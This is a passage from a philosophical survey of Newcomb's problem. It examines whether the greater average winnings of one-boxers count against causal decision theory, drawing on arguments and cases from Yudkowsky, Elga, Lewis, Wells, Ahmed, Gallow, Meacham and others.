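Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, cares more about getting the one-boxers' payoff than about explaining why they get it. He writes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) that "Rational agents should WIN", meaning that they should get whatever they care about, which may include other people's happiness. He thinks we should be loyal to a method of reasoning, which he calls a "ritual of cognition", only as long as we believe that it wins. He would give up even Bayesian probability theory if its choices systematically earned less than those of another method.

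Yudkowsky would first look at who leaves with the money, work out what those people have in common, and revise his idea of what is reasonable to fit. Most people instead start with an idea of what is reasonable and then ask whether reasonable people leave with a lot of money.

Two-boxers object that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky denies that the game is biased against rational people, because the predictor fills the box for everyone it expects to one-box, however they arrive at the decision. Players can therefore reason in any way they like. He agrees that someone could hand out money in a way that told us nothing about rationality. They could pay only people born with a certain gene, whatever those people chose. Or they could pay people for listing their options in English and picking the last one alphabetically, and refuse to pay anyone who picked the same option for another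 reason.

Yudkowsky then turns to a dialogue Joyce wrote for the version of the problem with a psychologist and a thousand-dollar bill. Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel if she wishes she were more like her, Rachel admits that she does, but explains that she wishes for Irene's options and doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky objects to this answer. He advises, "Just do the act you envy," because the only thing Rachel envies is a choice that she was also free to make.

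The advice is good if Rachel envies the act itself. Suppose she knows her account is empty. If she refused the bill, she would go home with nothing, and she doesn't envy that. She envies Irene for refusing the bill with a million dollars already in the bank. Yudkowsky can reply that the refusal and the million nearly always go together, but Rachel could copy only the refusal. His principle about envy therefore helps him only if the million counts as something Irene got by choosing. He concedes that he has no knockdown criticism of CDT.

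He also asks whether two-boxers would be so calm if they had more to lose, such as when the opaque box might contain a serum for a dying daughter. Ahmed cites a similar case from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent one contains a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to take only the opaque box, and thinks it reasonable to blame a two-boxer for gambling with other people's lives. Under CDT, one should take the gum as well. Most people would probably leave it, but a stick of gum is worth so little that even someone who is almost sure CDT is correct might leave it, just in case.

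### A university full of two-boxers

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a short play, imagines what a visitor would make of people who live by CDT. Ms Neutra, a potential donor, is touring a laboratory with Professor Causey, who keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and crying out in pain. He tells her that he does it to reduce the number of shocks he gets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who comes near, predicts whether they will touch it, and sets itself accordingly:

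| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Not touching | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching dominates not touching, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But the scanners are so accurate that, as far as Causey knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or received the worse shock. Cats that touch an outlet get a shock and avoid the outlets afterwards. New students know how the outlets work, but most still don't touch them. Causey thinks this is because they haven't taken his advanced course, and Neutra notices that the only people getting shocked are the experts on avoiding shocks.

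Causey looks ridiculous, and one-boxers think two-boxers are just as ridiculous. In a note, Elga quotes Ahmed's claim that, as surely as water wets us and fire burns, "so too will one-boxing enrich us, and two boxing will certainly not". Elga also suggests a reply for Causey, which is that the outlets look ordinary, so we may be picturing a man with his finger in an ordinary outlet, which would be foolish on any theory. One-boxers can answer that it is foolish because people who put a finger in usually get shocked and people who keep their fingers out usually don't, which is equally true of Causey's outlets. A causal decision theorist would say it is foolish because keeping your finger out would spare you the shock. But when Causey is about to get his usual shock, keeping his finger out would get him a worse one.

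In the second scene, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who gets out a stun gun and offers to shock her for her own good. A week ago, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it immediately gave Neutra twenty equally painful shocks. So Evidentia expects Neutra to have had one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and tries to say so, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears because either answer would persuade her not to fire, and not firing would be a sign that the twenty shocks had happened.

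Evidentia goes by average results, and she looks at least as mad as Causey. Elga thinks the two scenes differ only in their "window dressing" and that our reaction to at least one of them must be mistaken, but he doesn't say which. One-boxers who use the outlets against two-boxers therefore also have to explain why we should ignore our reaction to the stun gun.

### Is the choice responsible for the money?

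With a 90% reliable predictor, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers. They find the million far more often, which puts them $800,000 ahead, but they leave $1,000 behind every time. Everyone agrees that the choice is responsible for the missing $1,000. One-boxers still have to show that the choice, rather than whatever the predictor noticed about them beforehand, is also responsible for the $800,000.

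A correlation isn't enough to show this. Schwarz points out that people who fly first class are rich and most people who fly economy are comparatively poor, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make you rich. One-boxers can fairly reply that you know roughly how much money you have before you book, so buying the ticket tells you nothing new about it. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is still evidence about the money after you account for everything you already know.

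Nozick's ballplayer example is harder for one-boxers to answer. The man chooses baseball over graduate school because choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has a fatal gene. Men in his position who choose baseball live longer on average, and their choice is evidence about the gene even given everything they know. But choosing baseball doesn't make them live longer. One-boxers need to explain why they deserve credit for getting the million if the ballplayer deserves none for a long life.

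Ahmed tries to show that two-boxers could have had the million. He starts with a type of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has secretly put a chip in his brain. A certain pattern of brain activity always occurs before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the chip detects it, Black will step in and make Jones decide on Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never stepped in.

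Now suppose that Jones is choosing between two buttons, M and O. Pressing O pays him $1,000. The pattern always occurs a few seconds before he decides to press M, and if the chip detects it, Black arranges for Jones to get $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. According to Ahmed, he had an opportunity to press M, since nobody would have stopped him. And Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million, just as he had made sure that Jones couldn't vote for McCain. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

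Two-boxers can reject this argument by denying that Black took away Jones's chance to vote for McCain. The chip had detected nothing, so if Jones had decided on McCain at the last moment, with the past as it was, Black would not have stepped in. In that sense, Jones could have voted for McCain, and he could also have pressed M and got nothing. Ahmed accepts this and claims only that anyone who thinks Black did take away Jones's chance must also think that the two-boxer in this game had a chance at the million.

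## The case for aiming at the correct decision even when it pays less on average

Two-boxers usually leave with $1,000 but maintain that they decided correctly. Whether that claim is sensible depends on what they mean by "correct".

### What "correct" can mean

"The correct decision" could mean the one that is in fact best, the one that is rational given your evidence, or the one that the true decision theory requires.

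Nobody can sensibly make "best in fact" their general aim. Philosophers often show this with a case about ten miners trapped underground. All ten are in shaft A or all ten are in shaft B, you have no idea which, and floodwater is coming. You have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, they all live. If you block the other one, they all drown. If you block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only one miner drowns. The table gives the number of survivors:

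| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

With a credence of 0.5 in each location, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. So you should block neither, even though you are certain that another option is in fact better. EDT and CDT agree about this, since your choice is no evidence about where the miners are. Similarly, the firefighter took the middle door knowing that another door was better.

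According to Greene, most decision theorists think a person's beliefs define the decision she faces, whatever her actual situation. He compares this to the "subjective ought" in ethics, where what you ought to do depends on what you believe.

That leaves the other two senses. One-boxers and two-boxers both want to choose rationally given their evidence, and each side thinks its own theory says how to do that. If one of them is right, the rational option and the option required by the true theory are the same. The two could differ for someone who has good but misleading reasons to believe the false theory, because she might be reasonable in following it and still do what the true theory forbids.

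So neither the advice to make the correct decision nor the advice to maximise expected value settles how many boxes to take. Two-boxers also claim that people who make the correct decision can foreseeably end up poorer than people who don't.

### The money is already in place

Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone making a major decision should ask, about each act, what would happen if she performed it. Lewis answers the one-boxers' taunt on this basis, writing that two-boxers could not have chosen to become millionaires because "there were no millions to be had" by the time they chose. The typical two-boxer leaves with $1,000 because the boxes held nothing more, while the typical one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000 when she could have taken $1,001,000.

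Two-boxers sometimes add a friend to the story. She sits behind the opaque box, which has a glass back, so she can see what is inside but can't tell you. If she sees the million, she hopes you take both boxes, because you will then get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees nothing, she also hopes you take both, because you will then get $1,000 instead of nothing. So you know what she hopes even though you don't know what she sees. She knows more than you and has only your interests at heart, so it seems perverse to disappoint her by taking only the opaque box.

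One-boxers can reply that someone who can see into the box has evidence you lack. An evidential decision theorist who could see into it would also take both boxes, but you can't see inside and have to act on your own evidence. The miners case may seem to support this reply. A friend who knew the miners were in shaft A would be dismayed to see you leave both shafts open, but you should still leave them open.

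The friend in the mine wants you to block one particular shaft, and you can't do as she wishes because you don't know which. In Newcomb's problem, you do know what the friend behind the box wants, because she wants you to take both boxes whatever she sees. So the reply explains why you should sometimes do what a better-informed friend would reject, but not why you should do it when you know which option she favours.

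A better reply for one-boxers is that a friend who hadn't yet looked inside the opaque box would be delighted to hear that you were about to one-box, because that would be a sign that it holds the million. Two-boxers will answer that the friend would be delighted but still wouldn't advise you to one-box. Imagining the friend makes the dominance argument more vivid, but anyone who has already rejected that argument can consistently reject this version too.

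### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Lewis says the reason two-boxers are not rich is that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers to say "pre-rewarded", because the money comes first and the irrationality does not cause it.

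Greene objects that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever the player's reason for it, rather than irrationality. A predictor who paid people for being irrational, or for being evidential decision theorists, would create a quite different and less interesting problem. Greene thinks that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant only that the predictor rewards a predicted choice that is in fact irrational. In his view, anyone who judges choices by their effects should accept that rational people end up worse off here, without trying to "soften the blow".

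Greene is right about this. A two-boxer can't complain that the predictor singled her out for being rational, since it would have treated her the same if she had taken both boxes out of confusion. But his correction doesn't affect the argument that the money was already in place, because a predictor who rewards predicted one-boxing still puts it there before the player chooses.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers should accept the moral as well. Could a good enough predictor make irrationality pay, whatever rationality turns out to be? He tried to imagine a predictor who changes sides. From now on it will leave a million only if it predicts that you will make the choice with the lower evidential expected value, V, whichever that is. If the two choices tie, it will never leave a million. Suppose that it is still 90% reliable:

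- If one-boxing has the lower V, the predictor leaves the million for people it expects to one-box. But then V is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher V.
- If two-boxing has the lower V, the predictor leaves the million for people it expects to two-box. But then V is $901,000 for two-boxing and $100,000 for one-boxing, so two-boxing has the higher V.
- If they tie, there is never a million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and they don't tie.

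All three suppositions lead to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist. If you expect a predictor to reward one choice richly enough, that choice has the higher V and is rational by EDT's standard. A choice that is irrational by that standard can therefore make you a fortune only if you didn't expect it to.

In discussion, someone suggested to Lewis that the new problem is possible after all if the player is certain that she will do whatever is V-rational. She then expects no million and takes both boxes to get the $1,000. Because her credence that she will one-box is zero, her credence in the million given that she one-boxes is undefined, and the contradiction doesn't arise. Lewis replied that a person who is still deliberating can't already be certain what she will do.

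David Lewis concluded that "it's a standoff". Two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' riches prove anything, but one-boxers can just as consistently disagree. So two-boxers shouldn't offer "the riches went to the irrational" as an argument, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. Wells later described a case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which he thinks followers of evidential decision theory foreseeably end up poorer even though no choice is richly rewarded in advance.

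### Riches for people with blue eyes

Wells also replies to the argument from riches without assuming that one-boxing is irrational. He uses a game called Bluecomb, which has the same boxes but no predictor. Yesterday a reliable observer looked at you and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it judged that you have blue eyes. You know your eye colour.

Two players, Blue and Green, face Bluecomb every month. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box. Green has green eyes and always takes both. If the observer is right 90% of the time, their average winnings depend on their eyes and their choices as follows:

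| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-eyed player | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Green-eyed player | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Blue averages $900,000 and Green averages $101,000, the same averages as one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. But Blue throws away $1,000 every month and Green could not have done any better, so Green is the rational one even though Blue is richer.

Wells then imagines an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb and a "sane theory" that recommends two-boxing. He supposes that followers of the insane theory tend to have blue eyes and are therefore richer on average. Since their eye color explains the money, nobody should conclude that they are richer because the insane theory gives rational advice.

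Wells thinks the one-boxers' argument makes the same mistake. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing if and only if the scan detects a neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. One-boxers are then richer because the predictor often gives people with E a chance at the million and seldom gives one to people without it. That would make B2 false, since B2 says that the best explanation of the one-boxers' riches is that EDT advises them rationally. Wells compares the two-boxer's envy to that of Green, who would like Blue's eyes and the money that comes with them but doesn't want to decide as Blue does.

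One-boxers can reply that Bluecomb players know their eye colour. Blue's choice therefore gives her no new evidence about the million, and EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb just as CDT does, as Wells notes in a footnote. A one-boxer can insist on comparing only people who have the same evidence. In Bluecomb, that means comparing players with the same eye colour, and within each colour two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers. In Newcomb's problem, a player doesn't know whether she has E, so nothing she knows divides the players in this way.

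This reply successfully defends EDT against the charge of being the insane theory. An evidential decision theorist can consistently dismiss Blue's riches while taking Eva's seriously. But Bluecomb does refute the cruder idea that whoever has more money must be choosing better.

I don't think it rescues B2, though.

 

B2 is a claim about what explains the money, and that explanation doesn't seem to depend on what the players know. Suppose the Bluecomb players have never seen a mirror, and whatever makes people's eyes blue also inclines them to take one box. Taking one box is now evidence of blue eyes, so EDT recommends it. But one-boxers are still rich because the observer saw that their eyes were blue. A one-boxer can say that these players should take one box, but she can't reasonably support this by pointing to why they are rich, just as the ballplayer in Nozick's example couldn't take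 credit for a long life.

One-boxers can also reply that the prediction tracks how people choose, whereas eye colour doesn't. If Green resolved to one-box from next month, the observer would still see green eyes. If a two-boxer became a convinced one-boxer before the next scan, the predictor would probably detect the change and fill her box. So the chance of a million is open to anyone who can become a one-boxer in time, unlike an advantage fixed by having blue eyes.

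This is a real difference between the two games, and it is a good reason to become a one-boxer before the scan. But it isn't a reason to take one box for someone already standing in front of them. If she changed her mind now, the contents of the opaque box would stay the same. One-boxers can reply that the prediction would have been different too, but that is reasoning backwards from the choice to the prediction, like saying that if a man had got up earlier, he would have gone to bed earlier. Two-boxers deny that this kind of reasoning should guide a choice.

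### When it is fair to compare people's winnings

Wells thinks winnings are a guide to rationality only when the players had equal opportunities, because how well people do depends on their circumstances as well as their decisions, and we don't blame people for bad circumstances. Dudley, who pays $3,000 for the coin-toss box, finds the cheque in it as often as Watson does, so he can blame only his own decisions. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, one-boxers find a million in front of them nine times as often as two-boxers do, so their opportunities are unequal.

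One-boxers could accept a more general rule, on which it is fair to compare two people only if their situations differed only in their choices and in whatever those choices made a difference to. Comparing Blue with Green breaks this rule, since neither player's choice makes a difference to her eye colour. Whether the rule allows us to compare one-boxers with two-boxers depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the comparison is unfair, because the opaque boxes had different contents and the players' choices didn't cause that difference. If it means "be evidence of", the comparison is fair, because a player's choice is evidence of what is in her opaque box.

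Greene describes two experiments that show the same disagreement, using Joyce's version with the bank account. In one, the experimenter controls for everything that the choice can't affect, including Friday's prediction. Everyone who accepts the thousand-dollar bill then ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused it. In the other, the experimenter controls only for things that the choice gives no evidence about, so the prediction varies. The people who refuse the bill then end up much richer than those who accept it. Greene calls this second experiment "nonstandard" because it would establish a correlation, not a causal relationship, but he doubts that this will trouble evidential decision theorists.

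So the argument from riches refutes CDT only if we already read "make a difference" evidentially, just as the reply about unequal opportunities refutes EDT only if we already read it causally. But the reply is enough for the two-boxer. One-boxers offered their riches as a reason for her to change her mind, and she can reject that reason by applying the standard experimenters ordinarily use to find out what a treatment does.

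### Whether a lack of opportunity is an excuse

Ahmed questions whether two-boxers can excuse themselves by saying they had no opportunity to get the million. In the causal sense, you have an opportunity to get something if one of your options would get it, given the past as it is. A two-boxer with an empty opaque box had no such opportunity. Ahmed's argument about Jones and the two buttons uses "opportunity" in a different sense.

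The excuse relies on the causal sense of "opportunity", and Ahmed doubts that lacking a causal opportunity is always an excuse. In Frankfurt's original example, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind, and would force him to change it if he decided against what Black wants. Suppose Black wants a vote for Obama and Jones decides on Obama by himself. Jones had no causal opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would have stopped him, but he still seems responsible for his vote. Ahmed suggests that a two-boxer might likewise be responsible for being comparatively poor, though he admits that this is at best a sketch of an argument.

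The argument from Jones's case has an obvious gap. Jones is responsible for voting for Obama because he wholeheartedly chose to, and a two-boxer can accept responsibility for taking both boxes in the same way. She denies only that she would have been richer if she had taken one, and Jones's case gives no reason to think she would have been.

Ahmed also notes that, with an imperfect predictor, a two-boxer doesn't know when she chooses that the million is out of reach. She therefore can't honestly say she had nothing to hope for. But if the million is there, taking both boxes gets her the million and the $1,000.

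### Wealth created and wealth held

Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, thinks it is too drastic to say that rationality has nothing to do with getting rich, so she looks for a better account of how the two are connected.

Chloe first suggests comparing the options in a single long run, with the boxes filled the same way for both. Two-boxing then always averages $1,000 more. She proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would do better in the long run you expect when you make that choice. Under this rule, only one-boxing is irrational.

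Erica answers with another game. A predictor who is 80% reliable has put $100 behind either a black door or a white door, whichever it predicted you would not open. If you choose black, you get $20 on average, while white would have averaged $80. If you choose white, the averages are reversed. By Chloe's rule both choices are irrational, although it is surely all right to open one of the doors.

Chloe then considers choosing between the doors at random, with equal odds, and calculates that she would average $50. That figure assumes that the predictor can't predict her choice. Erica points out that the predictor is still right 80% of the time about which door Chloe ends up opening, so she would average $20.

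After this, Chloe gives up trying to put both players in the same long run. She decides to judge each player by her own long run, and to count only the wealth that her choices created. To find how much an option A creates compared with the alternative B, take the difference between their payoffs in each circumstance, and average these differences using the probabilities conditional on A:

Wealth created by A = Σ P(K | A) × [u(A and K) − u(B and K)]

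On this proposal, a choice is irrational if the alternative creates more wealth or destroys less. Chloe uses the same conditional probabilities as EDT, but she compares payoffs within each circumstance, as CDT does. Two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000, no matter how reliable the predictor is. In the game with the doors, each choice destroys $60 on average, so either is permissible.

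Erica asks why they shouldn't just compare how much each player's fortune grew, since hers grew by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million into a bank account the day before. Refusing the $1,000 would then add nothing to Erica's fortune during the game, while accepting it would still add $1,000 to Chloe's. The two versions are alike in every way that matters, so the right measure should give the same answer in both, and growth during the game doesn't. Chloe adds that we don't consider someone a wise investor just because he inherited a fortune. She had an average of $101,000 available and took all of it, whereas Erica had $901,000 and left $1,000 behind.

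Gallow's proposal doesn't persuade Erica. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't cause the million to be there, but it was evidence that the million was there, and she thinks that is enough for her to deserve the credit. The proposal won't persuade other one-boxers who take this view either, but it does give two-boxers a measure in dollars by which they do better, so they can keep some connection between choosing well and doing well.

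The proposal is harder to accept in another of Gallow's games. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y always get $20. But someone who takes X gets only $10 less on average than she would have from Y, while someone who takes Y gets $70 less on average than she would have from X, which contained $90 on average. Under Chloe's rule, you must therefore take X.

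Erica calls this silly, and Chloe accepts it as another case in which the world rewards irrationality. But taking X is harder to defend than taking both boxes. A two-boxer knows that she is getting $1,000 more than she would have got by one-boxing, whereas someone who takes X expects, as she takes it, that she would have done better with Y. A two-boxer who finds that unacceptable can reject Chloe's rule and still take both boxes, because her argument for doing so relies only on the fact that she gains $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

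## Cases in which each theory's followers end up poorer

EDT's followers end up richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem. In some other problems they end up poorer, and in others CDT's followers lose money that EDT's followers keep. If average payoffs showed which theory is correct, we would expect the same theory's followers to do better in all of these problems.

### When you can see into the boxes

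Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so you see whether the million is there before you choose. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses it against one-boxers who taunt two-boxers for ending up poorer. Once you can see the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, followers of either theory average $101,000. Someone who would take only the first box whatever she saw in it averages $900,000. Some philosophers defend that policy, but it requires her to leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see that the first box is empty.

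Wells discusses a related game, Viewcomb, in which you can look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A causal decision theorist looks and takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist knows that she would also take both boxes if she looked, so she expects only $101,000 from looking. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expects $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence costs next to nothing.

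Viewcomb makes EDT look odd, but it doesn't make EDT's followers poor. With a fee of $100,000, they average $800,000, far more than causal decision theorists get. The richest players are those who look and then take one box anyway, and Wells thinks everyone will agree that they choose badly. He attributes their wealth, like that of the blue-eyed players in Bluecomb, to the opportunities they get.

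### Betting on baseball

In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which CDT's followers seem to do better than EDT's. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game you have to take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gain $1 | Lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Gain $2 |

Before you bet on a game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet, but not which team will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever message you hear, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1, and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So EDT's followers always back the team that usually loses, and they lose an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist reasons that the message has no effect on the game, so she backs the Yankees and gains an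 average of 70 cents a game.

Ahmed and Price replied in 2012. As Wells explains their objection, Arntzenius's argument runs together what a bettor expects before the message and what she expects after it. Before the message, she expects to do better with the Yankees, and EDT doesn't tell her to back the Red Sox. After it, EDT does tell her to back the Red Sox, but by then she rightly expects to do better with them. The figures for 1,000 bets of each kind show how both can be true:

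| | Told they will win | Told they will lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bettors | 900 gain $1 | 100 lose $2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox bettors | 100 gain $2 | 900 lose $1 | −$0.70 |

Among people who hear the same message, the Red Sox bettors always do better. They do worse overall only because they hear the bad message nine times as often. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, cite Ahmed and Price for the further complaints that it is odd for a predictor to announce whether a bet will win and that the argument applies only to what tends to happen in the long run.

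The causal decision theorist's 70 cents also rests on Arntzenius's assumption that she has no opinion about which bet she will make. Suppose instead that she hears she will lose and expects to back the Yankees. She should then expect the Red Sox to win, which makes betting on them look better. But if she expects to back the Red Sox, she should expect the Yankees to win. She can't settle on either bet, so we can't assume that she will always back the Yankees.

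### Whether only foreseeable losses count

In his 2014 book, Ahmed gives a similar defence of EDT for the game with transparent boxes. He says that a loss counts against a theory only if the person could foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who can see that the first box is empty can't foresee getting a million from it, whatever she does. So EDT doesn't tell her to do anything foreseeably worse.

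Schwarz accepts that EDT's followers never do foreseeably worse in this sense, but asks why this sense should be the one that matters. Ahmed compares options by their expected payoffs at the time of choice, using probabilities conditional on each option. EDT compares them the same way, so the test can't independently support EDT. The original argument didn't seem to assume that options should be compared this way, since it relied only on the fact that one-boxers end up rich and two-boxers poor. But if such crude statistics count in Newcomb's problem, they also count in the baseball case, where they seem to favour CDT.

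Schwarz thinks comparing winnings is informative only if everyone faced the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT order from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better meals are obviously no evidence for CDT. In his view, two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. In Newcomb's problem those facts include the contents of the opaque box, so his standard favours two-boxers. He admits he can't justify this standard without begging the question, but says Ahmed can't justify his own either.

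### Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells looked for a problem in which both sides would have to admit that everyone gets the same opportunities. He started from the coin-toss box, which holds either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.

He then added a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether you will buy it, and sets the light as follows:

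| | Predictor expects you to buy | Predictor expects you to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | A coin toss decides | Light on |
| Invoice in the box | Light off | A coin toss decides |

You may look at the light for free before you choose. If you would rather choose without looking, you have to pay $2,000.

Suppose that Eva, who follows EDT, sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor probably expected her to, in which case the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque. Buying is therefore a sign that she will almost certainly gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor probably expected that instead. The light would then be on whenever the box held the cheque and half the time when it held the invoice, so the cheque is only about two-thirds likely. If the light is off, similar reasoning shows that taking the box for free is a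 sign that it almost certainly contains the invoice, while buying it leaves about a one-third chance of the cheque.

With a predictor who is 99% reliable, Wells gets these evidential expected values:

| | Buying the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

So Eva knows in advance that if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for a box she could have for free, whatever the light shows. Before she looks, her choice is no evidence about the cheque, so she expects to lose $2,000 on average by buying the box and to gain $1,000 by taking it for free. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to stop herself from looking, then takes the box for free. Her expected return is $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, which is better than the −$2,000 she expects from looking.

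Casey, who follows CDT, keeps her money at both stages. If x is her credence that the box contains the cheque, the causal expected value is $10,000 × x − $7,000 for buying and $10,000 × x − $4,000 for taking it for free. The second is always $3,000 higher, so the light doesn't affect her choice and she has no reason to avoid it.

Over many months, Eva gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half, an average loss of $1,000 a month. Casey gains $6,000 half the time and loses $4,000 the other half, an average gain of $1,000 a month. A fair coin toss determined the contents of both their boxes, so Eva can't attribute her losses to the contents. Wells concludes that Casey is richer because CDT gives better advice.

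The second stage of this game resembles the baseball bets. With a perfect predictor, among people who saw the light in the same state, those who look and then buy do $333 better than those who look and take the box for free. But the buyers see the light on a quarter of the time and the others three-quarters of the time, so the buyers average −$2,000 and the others $1,000. An evidential decision theorist can therefore defend buying by insisting that we compare people with the same evidence. But this doesn't account for the $2,000 that Eva pays before she has seen anything.

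### Whether Eva only lacks the power to bind herself

Eva would like to look at the light, or ignore it, and then take the box for free. She pays the fee because she can't trust herself to do that. Perhaps she is poor because she can't commit herself in advance, not because of EDT.

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this kind of excuse in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers Eve half of the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece never changes whether the total number is finite or infinite. So under both EDT and CDT, she should take every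 piece, and she ends up with −9. If she could irrevocably commit to stopping after 100 pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his co-authors don't think this counts against either theory. They say only that being able to bind oneself can be extremely useful. Meacham turns their suggestion into a general rule, the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves.

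The principle would help EDT a great deal. If evidential decision theorists could bind themselves in advance, they would commit to one-boxing before seeing into the transparent boxes and to backing the Yankees before hearing the predictor. In Newcomb Coin Toss, they would commit to taking the box without paying the fee. They would no longer be poorer than anyone else in these cases. But CDT's followers would still be poorer in a Newcomb problem where the predictor made its prediction before they were born, because no commitment of theirs could affect the prediction.

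Meacham rejects the principle because a person who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. That Eva would do well if she could bind herself doesn't show that she does well in the situation she is actually in. Being omniscient would also be useful, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

He does accept the weaker principle that if no decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, we shouldn't hold that result against any particular rule. That principle doesn't help EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, because CDT avoids the loss there without binding.

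Wells adds that the excuse fails to explain the difference between the two women, since Casey can't bind herself either. An evidential decision theorist might answer that a shared weakness can harm only one of the people who have it, as when two people can't swim and only one falls into a river. But Casey doesn't need to bind herself, because she will still want to take the box for free after she sees the light. Eva needs to bind herself only because EDT's recommendation will change. Her decision theory is therefore part of the explanation, even if her lack of willpower is too.

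### Whether Eva and Casey face the same problem

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that Eva and Casey don't start with the same evidence. Eva knows that she will follow EDT when she sees the light, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. This difference affects what they should do at the first stage, so comparing their winnings isn't a fair comparison. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but agree with Ahmed's objection.

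Weatherson thinks that if this complaint is fair, it also undermines the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem, where Eva and Casey have different expectations about the opaque box. Ahmed could reply that they at least share their conditional credences in that problem. In Newcomb Coin Toss, they disagree about what to expect given that they look at the light, since Eva expects to lose $2,000 on average and Casey expects to gain $1,000.

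This makes Ahmed's position consistent, but it is a weak defence of EDT. Eva has a worse outlook than Casey only because she will use EDT after she looks, so what she calls unfair is a result of her own decision theory.

Weatherson also offers a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint. Someone called Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss, then publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears this and guesses how it landed. Chooser's payoffs are:

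| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Chooser says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and Chooser says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and Chooser says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and Chooser says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly how the coin landed. Before the game, it predicted almost perfectly what Chooser would say on heads and on tails. If it can't infer anything about the coin from her word, or if she says something it didn't expect, it tosses its own coin and guesses accordingly.

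On heads, every theory recommends "Up". On tails, Chooser's expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would say on tails:

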